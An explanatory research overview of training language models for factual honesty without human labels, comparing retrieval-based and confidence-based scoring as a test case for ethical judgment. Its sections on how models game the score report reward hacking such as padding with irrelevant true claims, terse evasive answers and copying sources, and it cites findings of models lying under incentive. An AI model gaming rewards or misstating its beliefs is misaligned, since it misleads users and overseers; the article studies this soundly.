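# Factual honesty as a test case for improving AI ethical judgment without labels

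## What makes an answer checkable, and where factual honesty falls

Developers build a large language model, a program that produces text, in stages. The early stage yields a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant, and many of them rely on people who read the model's answers and mark the better ones. That work is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about nine minutes for a professional to fact-check one machine-written biography, and about $2,000 for 505 of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model on its own outputs, scored without any human judgment, which is called label-free self-training.

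Answers are easiest to check in fields such as mathematics, where a program can compare them with a known result. They are hardest to check in ethics, where people have no agreed test of a right answer. Statements of fact lie between the two. People can look up some of them, can judge others only by the model's own confidence, and cannot settle the rest. Factual honesty is therefore a natural test case for whether a model could improve its ethical judgment without labels.

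### Three meanings of "checkable"

Suppose someone asks a model three questions. The first is "What is 347 plus 586?" The second is where a certain provincial botanist of the 1840s was born. The third is a moral question about Ana, who promised to drive her brother to the airport but stayed at work to cover for a sick colleague. Was it wrong of her to break the promise?

People who call a question checkable may mean that it has a correct answer, that someone has a procedure for finding that answer, or that checking a proposed answer takes less work than producing one. A question can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. The sum has a correct answer (933) and a procedure taught in school, but checking 933 by hand means doing the addition again. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the same point with two 900-digit numbers, and contrasts them with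 a Sudoku, which takes long to solve and moments to check, and with an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, since a competition problem is trivial to check with an answer key. The ease of checking therefore depends on what the checker has available as well as on the question.

The botanist had a birthplace even if the parish register burned, but whether anyone has a procedure for finding it depends on the surviving records. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a class of tasks that roughly fits this situation, in which the question alone does not fix the answer but the question plus some further information does. Here, the register would be that information. Even a good answer key does not guarantee a good procedure for checking answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*,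 had to redo an analysis of trivia answers after finding that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence.

The evidence on whether a fact is easier to check than to recall looks contradictory. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had base models judge their own answers to trivia questions and kept only the answers that the models rated highly. For the Qwen-2 family of open models, this filter raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size, even though the largest model answered about 41% of the questions correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same kind of filter raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26% but didn't help the smaller ones. Filtering probably did little for trivia because a model that never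 learned a fact has nothing to check it against. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, supports this explanation. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, whereas checking a recalled fact took essentially the same knowledge as recalling it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) still found a gap between recognizing facts and producing them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. They also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for basketball scores from around 2013. It recalled half of them, but when shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

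These results probably differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which are answers it finds plausible, and Lu and colleagues found that models lean toward accepting their own errors. Label-free self-training has to deal with the model's own mistakes, so the discouraging numbers are the relevant ones, at least when the model can check answers only against its memory. With search tools, checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer to a hard look-up question and only 18 to check one.

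Ana's promise is harder to classify. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers that hold regardless of anyone's opinion. If they do, the question about Ana has an answer, but people have no agreed procedure for finding it. If right and wrong depend on a community's code, surveying the community might work as a procedure, but no single answer would be correct everywhere. If moral statements are neither true nor false, there is no correct answer to find.

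Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, beginning with "objective truth", which he explains as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. That explanation works for sums, where truth and agreement coincide, but people can agree on a false answer to a moral question, as whole societies did when they accepted slavery. A benchmark of moral questions can still have gold labels, meaning the answers that its makers treat as correct, but a score against those labels measures agreement with whoever supplied them. Moral verdicts are also not obviously easier to check than to give, because checking even a short one like "It was wrong" means thinking through the whole case.

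For training, what matters most is whether a procedure is available to check the answer. In a checkable task, such as the sum, an available procedure can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a partly checkable task, a procedure can test only some answers or some parts of an answer. Much writing about facts is partly checkable. A short life of the botanist might contain a dozen claims, eight of them in an encyclopedia and four in no surviving document. Ana's promise is a value task, one whose answer depends on what is good, right or preferable, with no agreed test of correctness. The borders between these categories are not sharp. Even for computer code, often the textbook example of a checkable task, passing the tests is only part of fulfilling the user's intent. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that the real aim of checking code is to establish whether it fulfills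 that intent, which nobody can measure directly.

### The loop that the methods share

Label-free methods for mathematics, facts and ethics all use much the same loop. The model answers a question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The method scores each answer, then trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The loop can then repeat with the updated model.

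Song and colleagues write this down compactly. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, let $s(x,y)$ be the score, and let $w$ be a weight that is larger for better scores. The training target is then a new distribution

$$f_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(s(x,y)).$$

Suppose a model gives the right birthplace in 30% of its samples, and the scoring step keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, 24 right and 28 wrong answers remain, so the share of right answers rises from 30% to about 46%. Song and colleagues call this difference, here 16 points, the generation-verification gap. If the scoring step keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and training on the remaining answers doesn't improve the model's accuracy on birthplaces. Under the formula, an answer with probability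 zero stays at zero, so if the true town never appears among the samples, scoring can't make it more likely.

Repetition does not overcome this for long. When Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly on grade-school mathematics, the gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognize rare correct answers.

Preference training, one of two common ways to do the training step, needs only a ranking. Two answers to the same question form a pair, the score determines which is preferred, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Tian and colleagues, for example, sampled ten biographies of each person, which gives up to 45 pairs per person.

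Reinforcement learning uses the score itself as a reward. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then produces new answers for scoring. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a model trained on the reward alone tends to exploit flaws in that reward.

The methods differ in where the score comes from. It may come from a checker, which in the standard form, given in *CPMobius* (2026), assigns 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. It may come from documents, when a program looks for a source that supports each claim. It may also come from the model's own confidence, its estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) divides such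 scores into those based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words and those based on agreement among repeated samples. In an early success, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used agreement to raise a model's score on grade-school mathematics from 74.4% to 82.1% without giving it any correct answers (*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*). Finally, the score may come from coherence, which is how far a set of labels is free of contradiction and each label can be predicted from the others.

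These sources can lead to different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right in one sample out of ten and gives the same wrong answer in most of the others. Among 50 samples, there is a 99.5% chance of at least one right answer, which a checker will find. A majority vote will choose the popular wrong answer, however many samples there are. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* describes how, in general, more samples keep helping with a perfect checker, while majority voting stops improving.

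The loop will also run on tasks that have no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model to choose between pairs of stories. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. With a fixed scoring guide, the reward climbed steadily during training, but the stories showed no consistent improvement. The experimenters could tell these outcomes apart because readers' preferences are a reasonable test of fiction, but it is much less clear what could test a moral verdict.

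### Truth, honesty and calibration

Suppose the register survives and lists the botanist's birthplace as Linz. A model that learned from a mistaken biography treats Graz as the birthplace and answers "Graz". Its answer is false but honest, because an answer is honest when it matches what the model internally treats as true or likely. Another model might treat a dozen Austrian towns as possible birthplaces and still state "Linz" as fact. That answer is true, but the model is bluffing because it presents a guess as knowledge.

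*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the same distinction between stating what one believes and stating what is objectively true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put models in a setting that gave them a reason to lie about some fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what each model believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models are now old, and the exact figures matter less than the finding that greater accuracy did not come with greater honesty.

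In principle, one can compare a statement with a belief without knowing the truth, so one could ask whether a model's moral statements match its moral views. Ren and colleagues kept to verifiable facts and left out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated.

Some definitions of honesty don't catch a bluff. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count an answer as honest if it is the value the model considers most probable. By that definition, an unqualified "Linz" is honest even if the model gives Linz a 15% chance and every other town less. If a model gives inconsistent answers when asked neutrally, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. Catching a bluff requires checking how sure the model claims to be.

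A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence *q* are right in a fraction *q* of cases. A calibrated model can still know very little. If a model answers "Vienna" whenever it is asked where an obscure Austrian was born, states a confidence of 10% each time, and is right one time in ten, it is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless as a reference work.

It would also fail at discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. Cacioli compares two hypothetical models, here with 100 questions each. Model A gives 90% confidence every time and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the ten wrong answers. Model B gets only 80 right, and gives 95% confidence on each of those and 60% on each of the 20 it gets wrong. It is poorly calibrated, because its 95% answers are always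 right and its 60% answers are always wrong, for an average mismatch of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points. But a user who ignores every answer below 90% confidence is left with 80 answers, all correct.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the usual measure of discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model B scores 1 on this measure, and Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation, in which a predictor that always gives the same value has perfect calibration error but chance-level discrimination.

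Real models differ in this respect too. Cacioli tested four open models on trivia and measured their confidence by the probabilities they assigned to the pieces of text (tokens) in their answers. The most accurate model, at 63%, had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate, a base model at 48%, had the most informative. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and accuracy and informativeness were uncorrelated on another set of questions. But the results suggest that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how informative a model's confidence is.

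Model B is easily repaired by relabeling its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0%, but no relabeling can help Model A. Repairing Model B requires knowing which of its answers were right, as does measuring calibration or training it with scoring rules (formulas that reward confidence that matches accuracy). For questions about birthplaces, a sample of surviving registers is enough. For questions about broken promises, "right 90% of the time" has no agreed meaning until somebody supplies gold labels, and then the figure measures how well the model predicts those labels.

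### Two questions about transfer

Whether success with facts carries over to ethics involves two questions. The first is whether a method of scoring and training that works on factual questions also works on moral ones. Researchers can test this by running the same loop on moral cases, and the result depends on whether the chosen score gives any indication of which moral answers are better.

The other question is whether training a model only on facts, so that it becomes more accurate, better calibrated and readier to say "I don't know", also improves its moral judgment. To test this, developers would keep moral questions out of the training and ask them afterwards. A yes to one question would not settle the other. Coherence scoring might work on moral cases even if training on facts such as birthplaces didn't change the model's moral judgment. Such training might also make the model more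 careful in general, even if nobody ever found a usable score for moral answers.

Friedl and colleagues give a reason not to take the second kind of transfer for granted. They consider a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, training cannot distinguish a model that has learned to report correctness from one that has learned to predict the engineer's label. The two behave identically until they are given code with faults the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version: if training selects among capable models only by rewarding their behavior, it cannot guarantee an honest one, even with perfect feedback throughout. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. Still, a model with a spotless record on birthplaces might have learned to report what it believes or what the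 fact-checker would accept, and its answers about birthplaces would not reveal which it would do when asked about Ana's promise.

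## Scoring truth against retrieved documents

One way to score a factual answer without asking a person is to look it up. Tian and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2023. They tried scoring answers against Wikipedia and by the model's own confidence, which needs no article. They designed the Wikipedia version first, and later methods that check answers against documents keep most of its steps.

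### From ten biographies to a trained model

The method needs a list of requests but no correct answers. Given a request such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", a model writes ten biographies. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then splits each biography into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. If a biography says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951, the city and the year need separate claims because the city is right and the year is wrong.

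A third model checks each claim against the person's Wikipedia article and classifies it as supported or unsupported. Tian and colleagues used a small model from Meta's open Llama family, with extra training in fact-checking. The biography's score is the share of its claims that the article supports. This scoring procedure, FActScore, already existed for evaluating models, and Tian and colleagues used it to train them.

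Suppose biography A makes 12 claims and the article supports 9, while biography B makes 10 claims and the article supports 6. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.60, so the two form a preference pair with A as the better text. Only the ranking counts, so the pair would be the same if B had scored 0.74. Training on the pair makes the whole of A more likely, including its three unsupported claims. The method works only because, over thousands of pairs, texts with many errors are more often the worse text than the better one.

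The training step uses direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right),$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to text A, $\pi_0(A)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method resists drift from the starting model. Before training, both fractions equal 1, the bracket equals 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

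Tian and colleagues ran this with 7-billion-parameter models on two kinds of text, biographies and answers to medical questions. The biographies covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. The medical questions covered 200 conditions, 150 for training and 50 for testing, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. This gives up to 13,320 training pairs for the biographies and 13,500 for the medical answers.

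### What the 2023 experiments found

The fairest comparison is with the same model trained only to imitate the sampled texts. For Llama-2, preference training raised correct claims per biography from 12.19 to 17.06 and cut errors from 5.19 to 2.00. On the medical questions, correct claims rose from 11.75 to 12.53 and errors fell from 6.75 to 3.47. Meta's assistant version of Llama-2, trained on human preferences, made slightly more correct claims per biography (19.03) but also more errors (6.41).

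These counts come from FActScore, which also supplied the training signal, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the errors in Llama-1's texts, using the same Wikipedia articles. By the human count, the accuracy of biographies rose from 0.582 to 0.846. FActScore's figures were higher, at 0.669 and 0.921, but the gain was nearly the same, at about 25 points compared with 26 by the human count. For medical answers, the gain was 27 points by FActScore but 18 by the human count, about a third smaller.

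The trained models also wrote more stiffly. GPT-4 rated Llama-1's trained version as less conversational on 77.5% of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Models this small and old are now of historical interest, but the experiment showed that sampling, scoring and training can reduce factual errors without anyone marking the answers.

### Retrieval as a running reward

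Tian and colleagues scored one batch of texts before training began. Reinforcement learning needs fresh scores all the way through, which makes the speed of checking important. VeriScore, a later relative of FActScore that extracts only checkable claims and compares them with Google results, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then used it in the reward

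$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W.$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that the search results support, and $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The fraction measures precision, the logarithm rewards detail, and $W$ is a proxy for relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

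The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. Preference training with VeriScore raised the share of supported claims almost as much, to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time. The researchers used the win rate to guard against damage to other abilities. They didn't use human fact-checkers because of the cost.

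Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the graded score with a binary one. The reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with a VeriScore reward in the same set-up. The two rewards differed more in their side effects. The average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to open-ended requests, the score fell by less than one point with the binary reward and by more than twelve with VeriScore. The researchers stopped training when the score on any of these ability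 tests dropped by more than 10%, so the tests are not a fully independent check.

The same experiment gives a good idea of what the model learned. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. When it had to answer short questions about obscure entities without the option of declining, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training. The model had gained almost no knowledge, but had become much better at leaving out what it was likely to get wrong. (It also said "I don't know" more often, a behavior that depends on how a reward treats abstention.)

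Attempts to repeat these gains have had mixed results. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with each reward and scored them on a measure that combines precision with the number of correct claims. Llama-3.1-8B improved by about 6.5 points with either reward. Qwen3-14B gained between one and two points, and the two smaller Qwen3 models gained essentially nothing. The choice of measure can't explain the small gains, because a model that kept its correct claims and dropped its wrong ones would have scored higher on it too.

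Luo and colleagues used the same evidence differently, with better results. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against search results and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using only the reliable steps, and they trained the model to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to 71.8 and Qwen3-8B's from 65.6 to 69.1.

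Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reported more discouraging results in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and none substantially improved on the untrained model. With the three-part reward, web searches supported 34.2% of the claims in the model's biographies, against 35.1% before training. But this run used only 11% of the original number of training steps and adjusted a small add-on instead of the whole model, so it can't refute the original result. Since Luo and colleagues also found a clear gain on Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement there is probably real, though it seems to depend heavily on the model and the amount of training.

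### How models game the score

One weakness of scoring by the share of supported claims is that a biography with a single safe claim gets a perfect score. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured what such answers leave out, using a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.334. The training also made the model worse at tasks that have little to do with facts, such as creative writing, where its win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

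All-or-nothing rewards give a model an especially strong incentive to leave claims out. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and an answer with twenty passes 12% of the time. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model too low, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this. The "+1" in the three-part reward also discourages omission a little, since an answer with a single supported claim earns 1/2, while one with nine supported claims out of nine earns 9/10.

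Wang and colleagues instead put the checklist into the reward, with half the weight on full support, 40% on coverage and 10% on a comparison with another answer. Coverage rose to 0.499 and the creative-writing win rate to 29.2%, but only 27.3% of answers were fully supported, so most of the gain in support disappeared. Rewarding coverage alone lowered that share to 9.7%. Some conflict between saying enough and saying only what the evidence supports seems unavoidable for a model with limited knowledge.

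If a reward counts supported claims, a model can also add true statements that are vague or beside the point. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early training. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model called him an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. They then trained models with different parts of the reward switched on:

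| Terms in the reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the best factual scores wrote the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. The reward for detail was meant to stop models from saying too little, but it encouraged padding with general statements, and the researchers left it out of their main model.

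The relevance term is also small. Biography A, with 9 of its 12 claims supported, scores 9/13, or 0.69, plus at most 0.1 for relevance. An off-topic answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95. Amatya and colleagues found real cases of this. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model gave an answer that said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. That model had been trained without the relevance term, but restoring the term made no measurable difference. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, so the short training run shows that the reward favors padding but doesn't show that the model learned to pad.

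A single verdict on the whole answer removes the incentive to pad, because adding true but irrelevant sentences doesn't raise the score. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested whether their design needed both the single verdict and the search for contradictions. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model shifted toward true but less relevant statements. When they asked the same checker for a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's preference for certain writing styles. A yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for both problems. It can still reward vagueness, since "he worked in several European countries" is harder to contradict than a list of towns, and only the penalty for drift discourages this.

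Other designs add further safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a simple penalty on the rate of false claims encourages the model to game it. The model's designers give redundant claims less weight and adjust the penalty according to how well the answer performs its medical task.

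A model given the source passages can easily score well by copying them, because a copied sentence always has support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) proposes giving credit only for sentences the model writes itself. Two judging models rated the resulting answers as good as the untrained model's and better than those from every other reward tested. The other rewards all raised the training score, but neither judge preferred their answers to the untrained model's.

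### How much of this is self-verification

These methods are label-free, but the model being trained does little of the checking. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, a separate fact-checking model judged them, and Wikipedia's editors supplied the facts. By their description, the sampled texts came from Llama-1 even in the experiments on Llama-2. If so, Llama-2 was not learning from its own writing.

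Later methods rely on outside help at other steps. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and check claims for an 8-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model judged relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check Qwen3-8B, and found the web pages by searching Google with existing answers to the training questions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash write the checklists. A smaller model may therefore be learning partly from a larger model's judgment.

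In principle, a model could do more of this checking itself. Comparing a claim with a paragraph takes reading rather than recall, so a model that doesn't know where the botanist was born could still tell whether an encyclopedia entry supports "Linz". This would remove the need for the larger model, but not for the encyclopedia, which supplies the new information. Without it, the model could only judge its answers against its own memory, which helped very little on trivia in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

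For moral questions, it is hard to find a document that could serve the same purpose. A retrieved article can support the claim that Kant thought people should keep their promises, or that most respondents in a survey excused someone like Ana, but those are facts about Kant and the respondents. Checking "It was wrong of Ana to break her promise" against either article has the same limit as scoring it against gold labels, and someone would first have to decide which source to use as the standard.

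### Missing, wrong and conflicting documents

Even for facts, the accuracy of the score depends on the documents. Suppose the model's short biography of the botanist makes twelve true claims, eight of which appear in an encyclopedia and four in no surviving document. A score based on support would be 8/12, or 0.67, and would rise to 1 if the model dropped the four undocumented claims. A score based on contradiction would be perfect, but it would also be perfect if the model had invented those four claims. Rewarding support therefore teaches a model to keep to well-documented matters, while rewarding the absence of contradiction does not discourage it from inventing claims where records are thin.

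The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing topics with plenty of documents. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, and Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded questions for which they found fewer than three documents. This makes training more reliable, but models get little direct training on obscure subjects, where they are least accurate.

In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the choice of documents affected the scores more than the choice of training method did. When they checked the untrained model's biographies against web searches, 35.1% of the claims had support, compared with 14.0% when they used only the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia also changed the ranking of the methods and moved the three-part reward from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

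The checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers judged by hand whether the retrieved web evidence supported each of 300 claims, and they agreed 78% of the time. Where they agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A model trained on such verdicts would lose credit for many claims that the evidence did support.

Wrong documents pose a different problem, because they can make a dishonest answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the only online biography mistakenly gives the botanist's birthplace as Graz, and the register that lists Linz has not been digitized. Both kinds of score then favor "Graz". A model that had learned the right answer elsewhere, and internally treated Linz as more likely, would score higher by stating what it took to be false. The methods assume reliable sources, and their rewards do not account for what the model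 itself believes.

If both documents are online, the outcome depends on the scoring rule. Under the binary rule, taken literally, "Linz" and "Graz" both earn a reward of 0, because "Linz" contradicts the biography and "Graz" contradicts the register. "He was born in Austria" and "The sources disagree about whether he was born in Linz or Graz" would both earn 1, although the second is more informative and more honest. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, human labelers marked claims with conflicting evidence as undecidable, and the analysis then counted those claims as unsupported.

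## Scoring truth by the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues also scored the same biographies and medical answers using the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia, because reference documents can be missing, wrong or contradictory, and someone has to find them before training can start. This second method assumes that a model's answers are more consistent when they draw on facts it has learned than when they are made up. It matters more for ethics than the retrieval score does, because it can also be applied to questions that no document settles, including moral ones.

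### From claims to repeated answers

As before, GPT-3.5 splits each text into atomic claims. It then turns each claim into a question that the claim answers. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" has to become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because a model asked only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split its answers between "cello" and "basketball". The model would then look unsure about the instrument only because the question was ambiguous.

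The model answers each question 20 times, with some randomness. A simple program groups answers that use the same words, ignoring minor words such as "the". The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 15 of the 20 answers to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are "Paris", the claim about his birthplace scores 0.75. The text's score is the average over all its claims, and preference training then proceeds as it did with the Wikipedia-based scores.

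As Tian and colleagues describe it, this score depends on how far the 20 answers agree with each other, whether or not they agree with the claim. If 18 of them are "Paris", a biography that says "Lyon" also gets 0.9 for that claim. A model this sure of Paris will rarely write "Lyon", so the flaw may do little harm. But it means the score mainly rewards a text for raising topics on which the model answers consistently and leaving out the others.

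### When agreement tracks truth

Agreement is a sign of truth only when the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model asked 20 times about the botanist's birthplace correctly answers "Linz" 12 times and names several different towns in the rest. If it gave the right answer more often, agreement would rise. But a model that learned from the mistaken biography might answer "Graz" 17 times and "Linz" three times, for a score of 0.85, and raising its agreement further would make it wrong more often.

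Comparisons between texts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two biographies of Albert Einstein differ in one sentence. One says that he was born in Ulm, which is true, and the model gives that answer in 16 of 20 samples. The other says that he failed mathematics at school, which is a popular myth. GPT-3.5 might turn this into "Which subject did Einstein fail at school?", and the model might answer "mathematics" in 18 of 20 samples. The true claim scores 0.8 and the myth 0.9, so training favors the biography with the myth. (The question also takes the myth for granted, which makes it harder for the model to avoid.)

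The method should therefore work better against invented facts than against misconceptions. A model that invents a birth date for an obscure person is likely to give a different one next time, but it tends to repeat the same answer when a myth appears thousands of times in its training text.

Overconfidence alone does little harm, because building preference pairs requires discrimination rather than calibration. Cacioli's Model B is badly calibrated but would still rank claims correctly. The perfectly calibrated Model A would be useless here because it is equally confident about everything, so every pair would tie, and Tian and colleagues discard ties.

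When a text's score is the average over its claims, an overconfident model can rank every claim correctly and still score the less accurate text higher. Suppose the two claims in text A have chances of 0.90 and 0.25 of being true, and both claims in text B have a chance of 0.55. A has the higher average, 0.575 to 0.55. An overconfident model might score A's claims at 0.95 and 0.50 and B's at 0.75 each. These scores keep the claims in the right order, but B now has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.725.

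In one experiment, the trained model's biographies were 79.4% correct when GPT-3.5 grouped the answers by meaning, and 84.0% correct when the program only matched words. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so adds noise to the rankings.

### Confidence compared with retrieval

The table below compares the two scores on the same tests by the number of correct and wrong claims per answer. The first row for each model shows the version that only imitated the sampled texts.

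| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, imitation | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama-1, retrieval score | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
| Llama-1, confidence score | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Llama-2, imitation | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2, retrieval score | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
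| Llama-2, confidence score | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training on the confidence score cut errors in Llama-2's biographies almost exactly as much as training with retrieval did. The share of correct claims reached 84.6%, compared with 89.5% with retrieval and 70.1% with imitation alone. The retrieval-trained model also made about five more correct claims per biography than with imitation alone, while the confidence-trained model made about one fewer, having mostly learned to say less. The same confidence training on Llama-2's assistant version raised correct claims from 19.03 to 20.91 and reduced errors from 6.41 to 4.84, so the loss of correct claims isn't inevitable.

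The method did worst on Llama-1's medical answers. Errors rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer, but correct claims rose too, so the share of claims that were correct went up slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%. The score may not suit medical questions. A stroke has many symptoms, so a model that knows them all could still give varied answers when asked to name one, and would then get a low confidence score.

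The gains on biographies are fairly solid evidence in that FActScore measured them but played no part in the training, so the model can't have learned to exploit that scorer. They are weaker evidence in that human fact-checkers looked only at the retrieval-trained model. The samples used to measure confidence also came from Llama-1 in every experiment, so Llama-2 learned from Llama-1's confidence, and only the Llama-1 rows show a model learning from its own.

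### Asking the model to judge its own claims

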